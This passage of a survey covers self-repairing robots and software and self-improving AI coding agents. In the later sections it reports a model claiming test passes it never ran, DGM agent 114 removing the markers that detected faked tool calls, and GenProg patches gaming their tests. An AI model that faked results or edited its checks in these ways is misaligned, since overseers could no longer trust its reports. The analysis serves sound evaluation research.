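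The new gaits were three to seven times as fast as the standard gait, but this is an easy comparison because the standard gait couldn't adapt. The damaged robot recovered 53% to 75% of the speed it reached with its best gaits when undamaged.

The search also depends on measuring distance correctly. The robot estimated distance with a camera, and when damage made the robot flip over, the software sometimes registered several metres of forward travel. A search for the greatest distance could then have selected flipping over as the best gait, an accidental case of objective hacking. Cully and colleagues prevented this by counting every reading below zero or above two metres as zero.

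### Robots that replace their own parts

Both of these robots learned to limp without repairing the damage. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) built robots that can take in new parts. Every part is the same kind of bar, called a Truss Link, which weighs 280 grams, extends from 28 to 43 cm, and has a magnetic connector at each end. The process counts as metabolism only if the robot carries it out alone or with help from robots made of the same parts, and takes in only energy and more of those parts.

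The main experiment started with six separate links. Three formed a triangle and three formed a star, and the two shapes then joined. The combined shape crawled off a ledge, folded into a tetrahedron and picked up a seventh link to use as a walking stick. With the stick, the tetrahedron moved at least 66.5% faster down a 10° slope.

Wyder and colleagues also showed robots repairing themselves. Structures knocked apart by an impact rejoined, and a tetrahedral robot with a stick attached shed a dead link and replaced it with one it found. If the new link matches the old one, the robot's old gait and body model should work again.

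But in every physical experiment, a person at a keyboard controlled the links by sending commands or starting prepared scripts. The work therefore shows that the hardware can supply its own spare parts, but not that software can detect a dead link and decide to replace it. Any repair time would partly reflect the operator's skill. Columbia Engineering's *Robot Metabolism*, the university's account of the project, argues that society can't rely on people to maintain its growing number of robots. A working robot made of Truss Links is also a supply of spare parts, so to remove the operator, designers would have to specify which machines a robot may take apart.

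### Recent legged and humanoid robots

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that keep learning after they enter service. The results below are measurements or demonstrations from the studies it cites.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Damage to a legged robot with 12 joints | A self-model learned from one onboard camera could detect the change and adapt the robot's behaviour |
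| A humanoid has fallen over | One controller, trained on seven humanoids, succeeded in up to 86% of attempts on robots it hadn't trained on |
| A 6 kg load, outside the training range | 93.3% of full tasks completed, against 60% for a rival method |
| Terrain that made a humanoid fail | The robot scanned it and retrained in simulation in under ten minutes, then succeeded |
| A fall that the robot can't avoid | A protective controller spread the impact when ropes brought down a full-size humanoid at 3 m/s |

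Only the first row concerns a damaged body. It continues the 2006 work, and Lipson is again one of the researchers. The new robot learns how it moves without being given a description of its shape, and it keeps comparing its predictions with camera images. The other results concern falls, loads and terrain, which undamaged robots also encounter. They are still relevant because a heavy load changes how a limb responds in much the same way as wear does. However, a controller that gets an undamaged humanoid back on its feet may fail if the robot's knee is broken.

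Many newer systems leave the main controller unchanged and add a small correction, which people can inspect or remove more easily than a change to the whole network. Removing the correction restores the original controller, but this only helps if the robot's body hasn't changed so much that the controller no longer works.

### Body drift

A robot that tests changes in simulation needs a model of its own body. As joints wear, sensors shift or technicians replace a hand, the real body comes to differ from that model, which Nguyen and colleagues call body drift. They propose it as a fifth route to misevolution, alongside the four that an earlier study found in software agents. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

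A simulation that wrongly assumes a healthy motor can approve a bad planner, just as a barrier filter with the same error can strand a worn rover. Suppose the rover starts with 10 units of charge and each step now uses 2. In the outdated simulation, it gets home with either the cautious planner or the variant without the reserve. In the factory, the rover with the cautious planner turns back at distance 2 with 6 units left and reaches the dock. With the variant, it goes on to distance 3, where it has 4 units left and needs 7.

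Adding more checks doesn't help if they all use the same simulation. If five independent checks each missed one bad change in ten, only one in 100,000 would get past all five. But checks that share a wrong body model will tend to miss the same changes. A wrong model can also make a safety rule fail even if nobody has edited the rule. Suppose wear raises the rover's energy use to 3 units per step and the model doesn't account for it. Even the cautious planner, with its reserve rule intact, then sends the rover to distance 2, where it has 4 units left, needs 7, and can't get home.

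A robot can check its model by continually comparing predicted movements with real ones, but the sensors it uses for this are part of the body that is changing. One monitor in the survey detected unfamiliar conditions 37% better than its strongest rival in simulation, but only 12.5% better on real hardware. Checks that don't rely on the model, such as a physical stop button, keep working even if the model is wrong.

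Nguyen and colleagues propose a sequence of safeguards. An update must be small, pass a test in simulation, preserve a protected set of safety skills and match what the operators want, and people must be able to pause the process or roll it back. Researchers have tested some of these ideas separately. For example, a humanoid trained with a control barrier function learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a separate safety filter. But Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces the rule about protected skills, and they say existing safeguards largely overlook changes to the body model.

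They also propose four measures of a robot's performance over its lifetime: how fast it adapts, how much it forgets, how much work it loses while adapting, and how often it breaks its safety limits. Adaptation speed is based on how long the robot takes to return to a chosen fraction of its earlier performance. Cully's six-legged robot typically recovers from all four of its injuries if that fraction is 50%, but from none of them if it is 90%, because its best median speed after damage is 75% of the original. A benchmark built on this measure would have to set the fraction according to the robot's job.

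### Repair crews, energy and bystanders

None of these experiments compares a robot's recovery with having a technician replace the damaged leg. The closest is Cully's makeshift repair, after which the search restored 94% of the undamaged speed, more than for any unrepaired injury. People may also have to help with the search, for instance by carrying the robot back after each trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later variant of the method, reset-free trial and error, whose name refers to doing without that step.

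Trials also use energy. If the rover were at distance 3 and needed eight trials at one unit each, none of which brought it closer to home, it would need 12 units to search and still get back. A full charge is 10, so searching there would take it out of its viability kernel. Nguyen and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to run the whole cycle of proposing, simulating and checking updates on board, within a robot's energy and heat limits.

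A second injury during the search would raise a different difficulty, because the robot's earlier corrections would no longer match its body. It might do better to discard them and start again from the original map. Cully's robot did not face this problem, since its condition was fixed in each run. Even the run with two missing legs began with both already gone.

The search also scores gaits only by distance, so it does not penalize one that makes the robot lurch into somebody. Even the trials could be dangerous near people, so the robot would need a separate limit on which gaits it may try.

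These robots changed their gaits, body models or parts, but not their safety limits. Cully's stopping rule shows why changing those limits would matter. The robot accepts a gait once its performance is close to the best still predicted, and that prediction drops after each trial that falls short. This works well for speed, because a slow robot is more useful than one that keeps searching. If the same rule applied to braking distance, a robot with worn brakes could accept the shortest distance it could still manage, even if that was too long to avoid hitting a person.

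## Experiments with software that repairs itself

Software can test a repair on itself faster than a robot can, because a patch takes only seconds to install or remove. A program can therefore try several patches and keep the one that works. But a patch counts as working if it passes whatever checks the evaluator runs, and in one well-known group of experiments, most of the patches that passed did so by deleting code.

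### One repair, from alarm to patch

*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, a system that patches a program while it is running, without source code or human help. In February 2008, ClearView defended an old version of the Firefox web browser against a team of engineers hired to attack it by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

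One of the team's web pages made Firefox compute a negative length for a piece of text. A copying routine treated this number as a very large positive one and wrote the attacker's data over memory that controls what the program runs next. ClearView's response followed roughly the same steps as IBM's control loop.

Before the attack, ClearView had tracked Firefox as it loaded twelve harmless pages and recorded conditions, called invariants, that held every time. One was that this length is at least 1. When the attack came, a monitor detected that Firefox was about to jump to code it was not supposed to run, and shut it down. This stopped the attack but left the user without a browser.

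ClearView then looked up the invariants that applied near the point of failure and added a check for each. It needed two more attacks to identify which invariants held in normal use and broke under attack. It used the broken one to generate a patch that sets the length to 1 whenever it is below 1. Firefox kept running during the fourth attack. ClearView accepts a patch provisionally if ten seconds pass without a new alarm, and its central server sends the best patch so far to every machine in the group, including those that nobody has attacked.

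Each of these steps can fail, and several did during the exercise:

| Step | How it failed or could fail |
|---|---|
| Learning | In one attack, the twelve pages had not exercised the faulty code enough to reveal the invariant that mattered |
| Detection | The monitors react to illegal jumps and to writes outside allotted memory, so a bug that only displays a wrong number sets off no alarm |
| Diagnosis | In another attack, the broken invariant was one procedure further up the chain of calls than ClearView was set to look |
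| Patch | One attack called for a rule about the sum of several lengths, and ClearView could only relate two quantities |
| Test | ClearView discards patches that crash the program or fail to stop the alarm, but would keep one that quietly garbled a page |
| Deployment | A compromised machine could send false reports and provoke a bad patch, a case that the rules of the exercise excluded |

### Ten attacks on a browser

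The hostile team built ten exploits. ClearView blocked all ten and patched seven during the exercise. It patched two more afterwards, once its developers had widened the diagnosis for one and added pages for it to learn from for the other. It never patched the tenth. The nine successful repairs took an average of 4.9 minutes from the first attack. Perkins and colleagues compare this with an average of 28 days for developers to write and distribute a security fix. However, a developer's fix usually has to deal with the cause of the bug, while ClearView protects the place where the damage appears.

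The attackers had full information about ClearView, including its source code and its developers' own analysis of its weaknesses, but the setup also favored ClearView in one way. Its developers chose learning pages that exercised parts of Firefox with known vulnerabilities, and confined the learning to those parts. ClearView would have had no invariants to enforce if the attackers had targeted another part of the browser. Extending the learning to the whole program would have been slow, since loading the twelve pages took 1,600 seconds with learning on and 5.2 seconds without it.

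ClearView's main side effect was to slow Firefox down. With all of ClearView's monitors running, Firefox took 22.7 seconds to load a set of 57 ordinary pages, up from 7.5. The hostile team compared patched and unpatched browsers on those pages and found no difference, and it could not trick ClearView into installing a patch when there was no attack. ClearView generated some harmful patches, including ones that crashed the browser, but detected the harm and discarded them.

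In one case, ClearView's automatic patch preserved more of Firefox's functionality than the developers' own fix. An exploit hidden in an image file made Firefox write outside a block of memory. The developers removed support for the image feature, whereas ClearView's patch corrected the faulty number that caused the error, and Firefox displayed the picture.

Perkins and colleagues recommend the method for programs where a small chance of odd behaviour is better than a certain shutdown. They consider it less suitable for programs such as compilers, whose output must be exactly right. ClearView counts a patch as successful if it keeps the program running, and a later review judged at least four of its nine successful patches to be correct as well.

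### Patches that passed by deleting

GenProg repairs source code rather than a running program. It starts with a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It makes variants of the program by deleting lines or inserting copies of lines from elsewhere in the code, scores each variant by the number of tests it passes, and makes new variants from the best until one passes them all. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs, for about $8 each.

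In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined those patches along with patches from two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They first checked whether each patch gave the right output on the tests it had supposedly passed, and then whether it really fixed the bug.

| System | Patches examined | Right output on its own tests | Equivalent to a single deletion | Correct |
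|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

The "single deletion" column counts only patches that gave the right output. It includes patches that insert a command to leave a function or program early. GenProg's five correct patches fixed just 2 of the 105 bugs.

Most of the 414 patches passed because the tests checked less than they appeared to. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal for "no error", so a patch could ruin the image and still pass.

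The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version. A patch that crashed PHP could therefore also crash the script, and the software that collected the results recorded some crashes as passes. GenProg's patches could thus change how its own evaluator behaved, although nobody had intended this.

Even with these faults repaired, the tests still favoured deletion. Suppose a program has $n$ tests, $m$ of them depend on a certain feature, and the program fails one of those $m$. Its score is $n - 1$. Suppose also that deleting the feature satisfies the failing test, for instance because that test only requires the program not to raise a false alarm. The other $m - 1$ tests now fail, so the score becomes

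$$n - (m - 1)$$

If $m$ is 1, deletion scores $n$, the same as a correct repair. If $m$ is 2, it scores $n - 1$, no better than leaving the bug alone. So deletion gets the full score when the only test of a feature is the one that exposes its bug. Qi and colleagues found that this was common.

One of the libtiff bugs was in a safety check meant to catch numbers too large for the program to store. The check sometimes fired when it shouldn't. A test covered that case, but none covered a case where the check should fire, and the patches removed the check. This reopened a known security hole that let remote attackers run code of their choice. The rover could lose its walkway rule in the same way if the only test of the rule was a case where it stopped the rover too early.

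The search also favours deletion. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so a variant usually either scored the same as the original or passed every test, and no intermediate scores could guide the search towards a proper fix. The search therefore depends largely on chance, and simple edits such as deletions are easier to find by chance than complicated ones. To show how little the evolutionary search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the corrected tests for 27 of the bugs, against 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for 3, against 2. It considered at most 1,700 candidates for any of those bugs.

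Better tests stopped GenProg's bad patches but did not lead it to good ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had got wrong. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect, and when they added two more tests it produced none. Tests can only filter the patches GenProg generates, and it could rarely generate the right fix by rearranging existing lines.

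Some of the deletions helped the programs survive. One patch removed a check that had stopped a web server from starting when it read an unfamiliar setting. Others removed the code that freed memory, which fixed a crash but let memory slowly run out. An evaluator that scored only how long a program kept running might keep both kinds of patch.

Of the 105 "bugs" in the benchmark, 36 were deliberate changes of function with nothing to repair, so the test was harsher than it looked. The reviewers were not neutral, since Martin Rinard co-wrote both the review and the ClearView paper, and his group was developing rival repair systems. But they published the patches and the tests that reveal their faults, so others can check the verdicts. They also cite a separate study of Java programs in which only 8 of 42 patches that passed the tests were undoubtedly correct.

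### Language models as repair crews

A language model can write new lines of code, whereas GenProg copies any code it inserts from the existing program. Language models can also read logs and run commands, so researchers have begun to test agents built on these models on faults in running cloud services, where the repair may be a restart or a corrected setting.

AIOpsLab, which researchers at Microsoft and several universities published in 2025, runs small cloud applications, introduces a fault and gives an agent one of four tasks: detect the fault, locate it, explain its cause or fix it. The agent with the best overall score succeeded in every detection task but only about 55% of repair tasks. In ITBench, which IBM researchers published the same year, agents resolved fewer than 15% of the scenarios in site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.

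Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The gap between detection and repair is less tied to particular models, because a repair has to fix the fault without breaking anything else. AIOpsLab therefore checks the state of the whole application after a repair, not just the part that had the fault.

An agent could pass a check that all services are running without making a proper repair, as was possible with GenProg's tests. If a service failed because it lacked permission to read a database, the agent could give it permission to read and change everything, and every indicator would return to normal. A test of safe repair would also need to compare permissions before and after the repair and confirm that the service still refuses requests it should refuse.

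### Rebuilding from a blueprint

If a system keeps a complete description of itself, it can restore a lost part without inventing a fix. In *Artificial DNA* (2018), Brinkschulte applies this idea to embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars. He builds each system from a small set of standard elements, such as sensors, controllers and arithmetic units. The "DNA" is a list with one line for each element, giving its type, its settings and the elements that receive its output. A basic line takes 64 bits, so a kilobyte holds 128 lines and every processor core can store the whole list.

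The cores divide the work by exchanging signals that Brinkschulte calls hormones, which indicate how well each core suits each task. When a core fails, its hormones stop. The remaining cores detect this and use the list to take over the missing elements, in a time proportional to the number of elements lost. A conventional car might run its anti-lock brakes on one control unit with one backup, and lose anti-lock braking if both fail. Under Brinkschulte's scheme, any core with enough spare capacity could take over part of the braking software.

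This kind of repair hardly needs a diagnosis, because it makes no difference why the core failed. But missing hormones show only that a core has stopped signalling, so a core that keeps signalling while it computes wrong values would keep its tasks. Brinkschulte suggests running important elements in duplicate to catch such errors, but leaves this to future work. A mistake in the list would be worse, since every core has a copy and would reproduce the mistake when rebuilding.

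He first ran a simulation with dummy elements, and the surviving cores reallocated and reconnected them correctly. He then built a prototype with working controllers that runs on ordinary PCs and on the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

### Dalek

*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a program that combines a stored description of its components with a language model that can write new ones. The components communicate only by messages. A registry holds the text of every component the program is supposed to have, and permanent logs record what has happened to it. The program counts as healthy when its actual components match the registered ones.

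In the simplest repair experiment, Xie stopped the machine, deleted the log of one group of components and restarted it. Since Dalek derives its current structure from its logs, the group no longer existed. The constructor, the part that installs components, compared the registry with what was there and rebuilt the missing group. This restored the components and their connections, but not their history. The test did not use a language model.

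A language model did take part when a repair required new code. In a run that took four minutes, Xie removed the component that lets Dalek copy itself and confirmed that copying no longer worked. He then sent the machine a specification of what the component had to do, but not its old code. The model wrote a replacement, a compiler inside Dalek tested it, and the constructor installed it. The machine used the new component to make a copy, and the copy used it to make another.

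Another experiment shows how an internal test can miss a fault. Several Dalek machines were supposed to monitor one another and restart any that failed. The model had written the monitoring component, and Dalek's compiler had passed it. When Xie killed one machine, its neighbour detected the failure but did not restart it, because a formatting error had made the restart command invalid and the system had discarded it without an error message. Xie found the fault and sent the model a diagnosis with the old code. About 70 seconds later the model had replaced the component, and the neighbour restarted the failed machine.

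Xie reports the experiments with the language model as single runs, so they show that such repairs are possible but not how often they succeed. He also describes damage that Dalek cannot repair. If the component that receives requests for the constructor dies without a successor, nothing can install a new one. And if a message crashes the underlying software, it remains in the log as unprocessed, so the machine receives it again and crashes each time a neighbour restarts it.

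The registry can also be wrong. A component with the necessary permissions can install one thing and register another, and later repairs will restore the false entry. Xie expects such errors to disappear because the descendants that inherit them will fail. That may be true of errors that stop a machine from working, but a machine that has lost a behaviour constraint may still work.

### Who set the target?

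Xie calls these properties self-maintenance and self-evolution, but he writes that in every experiment "what to change, what to repair, and whether the result is wanted" came from outside the machine. One can also ask, for each step in the other systems, whether the decision came from outside.

| Repair | Who noticed the fault | Who found the cause | What set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearView, Firefox attacks | Software | Software | No crash and no further alarm |
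| GenProg, 105 bugs | People, through a failing test | Software, in a file that people chose | The developers' tests |
| Artificial DNA, dead core | Software | Nobody needed to | The stored list |
| Dalek, deleted group | Software, once Xie restarted it | Nobody needed to | The registry |
| Dalek, failed restart command | Xie | Xie | Xie's description of the component |
| Dalek, lost copying | Xie, who removed the part | Xie | Xie's specification |

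Self-healing includes detection and diagnosis as well as repair. By that definition, ClearView in 2009 was more autonomous than Dalek was in its two repairs with a language model, although the model could write far more varied code. In both cases, Dalek carried out a repair that somebody had already specified and made the result part of itself. In the copying experiment, it also passed the result on to its copies. To claim that Dalek maintains itself in the fuller sense, Xie would have to leave it with faults that nobody had pointed out and count how many it found, how many it fixed and how much it broke.

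An outside standard also has a safety advantage. The model in Dalek has no permission to change the machine directly and must send requests to the constructor, but the constructor granted its request for a copying component that could alter the machine and start new ones. Because Xie supplied the specification, the machine could not rewrite it to make this repair look successful. Xie suggests that a later version could store its specifications internally. That version might detect a missing function without being told, but it might also be able to rewrite the standard for its repairs.

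## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite their own code

In the Dalek experiments, a person decided what the machine should replace. Since 2025, researchers have also built coding agents that choose their own changes. A coding agent is a language model inside a harness that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Most of these experiments keep the model fixed and let the agent rewrite only the harness. Ren and colleagues describe this as typically faster and easier to reverse than updating the model. A rewrite counts as progress if it does well on tests, so it matters who controls the tests.

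### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with experiments. Their program, the DGM, starts with an archive of one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another that can only view or overwrite whole files.

In each iteration, the DGM picks a parent from the archive at random. The weight of agent $i$ in this draw is

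$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solved 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the DGM picks it nearly three times as often. An agent at 20% with no children still gets about 0.05.

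A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a feature request for one general improvement. The parent implements the request in its own code, which produces a child. The DGM tests the child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. It adds the child to the archive if the child runs and can still edit code, even if the child scored lower than its parent.

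Keeping low-scoring agents lets the search recover from a bad step. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the line later surpassed all its earlier scores.

The DGM can't edit the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark. But the diagnosing model is given the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could in principle have put answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications and found no sign of this.

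### Gains, costs and comparisons

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix reported problems in real Python projects, and in Polyglot, they must solve programming exercises in several languages. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they also ran versions with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
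|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

There was almost no progress without an archive. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where improved agents make the later edits, accounted for less than half of the gain. A fixed editor with an archive achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot.

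Even that smaller part is uncertain, because some of the DGM's lead may come from extra computation. Its SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, against $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or without the archive. Xie's Dalek paper cites a 2026 study that gave the methods equal budgets and found that evolving a harness automatically did not consistently beat using more computation on each task.

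The scores in the table come from tasks that also guided the search, which tends to inflate the best agent's score. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks rather than 38%. That was still more than double the starting agent's score, which stayed about the same. Three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The DGM gave its agents a tool that views selected lines and replaces a single passage, and made them try again if a patch was empty or changed only test files. Such changes can help other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, against 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, did only slightly better than the starting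 agent on the two Claude models, solving 33.3% of tasks against 32.0% on one and 36.8% against 35.6% on the other. Many of its improvements seem to have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues count this result as evidence that the improvements are general.

The benchmark has since lost much of its standing. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had screened it to leave only solvable tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

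These faults distort the DGM's absolute scores more than its comparisons, because the starting agent and its descendants used the same model and were scored on the same tests. But a harness could also raise its score by helping the model reproduce a fix from its training data.

### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also tried the DGM on an honesty problem. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to read, it sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

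To detect faked tool calls, the researchers made the harness write markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point on a task for avoiding fakes, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks.

In a run of 150 iterations, one lineage made real progress. It first improved the records of tool use, so that fake calls were easier to spot, and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when no tool had run. The resulting agent, number 96 in the archive, scored 1.67. Deleting a fake call keeps a false test result from misleading the agent later, though it doesn't stop the model from producing fake calls.

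Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, which it had been instructed not to change. The new code stored each tool call in what a comment called a "structured format", which looks like ordinary tidying. The log no longer contained markers for the model to imitate, so the checker found no fakes, even though the model could still produce some.

This is objective hacking, and it worked even though the agents could not see the checking functions. Zhang and colleagues found such hacking more often when those functions were visible, but they don't report rates. Hiding the checker seems to help, but it wasn't enough here because the agent could still edit the record that the checker read. GenProg's patches had benefited similarly by crashing the script that tested them. Nothing shows that the agent intended to deceive, and selection alone can defeat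 a test, as it did in Ofria's experiment with digital organisms.

The DGM keeps every agent and every change, so the researchers could look up what agent 114 had done and catch the hack. Judged by score alone, agent 114 would have ranked above the agent that had partly solved the problem.

### Judging a variant by its descendants

An agent that scores well may have descendants that score poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues at KAUST, a Saudi university, introduced in 2025, therefore judges an agent by the results of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the program chooses where to branch next by keeping a probability distribution over each clade's success rate, drawing one value at random from each distribution, and expanding the clade with the highest draw.

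Suppose agent A solves 45% of its tasks, but its clade has solved 30 out of 100. Agent B solves 35%, but its clade has solved 45 out of 100. If both have the same number of children, the DGM would usually pick A, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would nearly always pick B. A third clade with two successes in only five attempts has a much wider distribution, so its draw is sometimes the highest and it gets picked.

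Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true long-run productivity of every clade could simulate the original Gödel machine. In practice, a program can only estimate that productivity from the tests it has run so far.

The method also increases the harm a faulty evaluator can do. If agent 114's descendants inherited its lack of markers, they would all escape the check for faked tool calls. The clade would look exceptionally productive, and more of the search would go to it.

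### Editing the editor

The DGM relies on coding skill carrying over to self-modification. Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding probably also gets better at rewriting itself. Getting better at an unrelated skill, such as writing poetry, would not have this effect.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which makes the edits. The meta agent can rewrite both agents, including its own instructions. In the main experiments, the underlying model, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

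On Polyglot, the system gained about as much as the DGM, though nobody had designed it specifically for coding. It did significantly better than earlier self-improving systems at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing reward functions for a simulated robot. The meta agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance. Hyperagents evolved on the paper and robot tasks were also good at producing agents for grading mathematics, and nearly all of that advantage came from the transferred meta agent. This is better evidence of learning how to improve than the DGM provides. *Hyperagents* describes self-accelerating improvement as a long-term motivation and does not claim to have shown it.

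Other researchers have found the system harder to reproduce than these results suggest. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that three openly available models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken patches when used to run the system, so its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Similarly, Xie describes an earlier self-improving program, STOP, that got better over its iterations with GPT-4 but worse with weaker models. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* also found that the published HyperAgents code accidentally leaked an answer key, and corrected the leak. It is unclear whether the leak raised any of the original scores.

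### Predicting the effect of an edit

Nearly half of the DGM's variants on SWE-bench lost the basic ability to edit code, and the DGM detected this only by building and testing them. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, October 2026) added a forecaster called the Improvement Dynamics Model to HyperAgents.

The forecaster is a program that gives a fixed language model the parent agent's results, the proposed edit and the history of earlier edits. For each coding task, it estimates the probability that the new agent will solve the task, submit a wrong patch, submit nothing or fail to finish. If the predicted overall score, corrected for the forecaster's past bias, is below the parent's actual score, the meta agent gets the forecast and one chance to revise the edit. The system then tests the new agent even if the forecast is poor, so the forecaster cannot block an edit. A "harmful"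 edit here means one that lowers the score, not one that makes the agent unsafe.

In one case, an edit left part of an instruction outside its quotation marks, which broke the program. The forecaster gave every task an 88% chance of not finishing. The meta agent checked the file, fixed the quotation marks, and produced an agent that solved 11 tasks.

The starting agent solved 16.3% of 166 coding tasks that were not used during the evolution. Based on the median gain over five runs, agents from plain HyperAgents solved about 21.7% and agents from the version with forecasts about 29.5%. A full run with forecasts used about 170 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, compared with 49 million without. On a measure that rewards finding good agents early, the version with forecasts scored 46% higher when both versions ran for the same number of generations, but only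 11% higher when both used the same number of tokens.

Xie and colleagues also tested a cheaper idea, telling the meta agent to reconsider every draft once, with no forecast. New agents then solved an average of 29.25% of ten preliminary tasks, up from 17.0%, compared with 29.5% for selective revision with forecasts. Forecasting scored 4.4 points higher than plain reconsideration on the measure of early success, but the 95% interval (−6.5 to 9.3) includes zero. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having the meta agent check its work. Forecasts probably add something, since a version that revised every draft with a forecast reached 36.5% on the preliminary tasks, but that version was the most expensive.

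The meta agent can also rewrite the forecaster, under stricter safeguards than those on the agent itself. Every five generations, it may propose a new version, which replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five edits better. The meta agent can't fit the new forecaster to the results of those edits, because the results don't exist yet when it writes the proposal. It also can't change how the system scores forecasts.

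### Agents that write their own tests

All these systems use a benchmark that somebody else wrote. Many jobs have no such benchmark, and one option is to let the agent write its own tests as it works. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this with Atari video games in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. Over ten rounds, a language model revised both a program that played the game and the tests that judged the program. Meanwhile, the researchers measured the program's real score in games the model never saw.

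The two measures were largely unrelated. GPT-5.5's programs scored a perfect 1.00 on their own tests in all five games. But in actual play, the Pong program scored −21, losing every point and doing slightly worse than random play. The Seaquest program scored 0, compared with 68 for random play. If the model misunderstood what a game required, it could build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test, so this mismatch could arise without cheating.

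Guo and colleagues then compared several ways of deciding whether to keep a revision. One let the model change its tests only to make them stricter. Another, called SEAL, audited each revision by running the old and new programs through a hidden set of games. If the new program was clearly worse, SEAL restored both the old program and the old tests. The model learned only whether SEAL had accepted its revision. In a further variant, it also saw the audit scores. The table gives the real scores in Breakout, averaged over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and a human player 30.5.

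| Model | Own tests only | Own tests, stricter changes only | Hidden audit (SEAL) | Audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The hidden audit beat self-testing for every model. Forbidding easier tests mostly failed, presumably because a test can become stricter and still measure the wrong thing. Revealing the audit scores never helped and sometimes made results much worse, which is consistent with what happened when the DGM could see its checking code. The individual scores are rough because there were only three runs per cell, and Doubao's 35.1, for example, has a spread of 26 points either way. Not all of the improvement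 came from the audit. MiniMax's program already scored 12.8 when the model's own tests decided whether to restore the old version, so rollback accounted for most of that model's gain.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any check that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the check rejects a good revision and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a bad one. Then

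$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - TV$$

where $TV$ measures how different the visible evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If $TV$ is 0.1, a check that rejects only 10% of good revisions must accept at least 80% of bad ones. Asking the agent to examine the same evidence more carefully can't overcome this. An outside signal can, provided it responds to the difference that matters.

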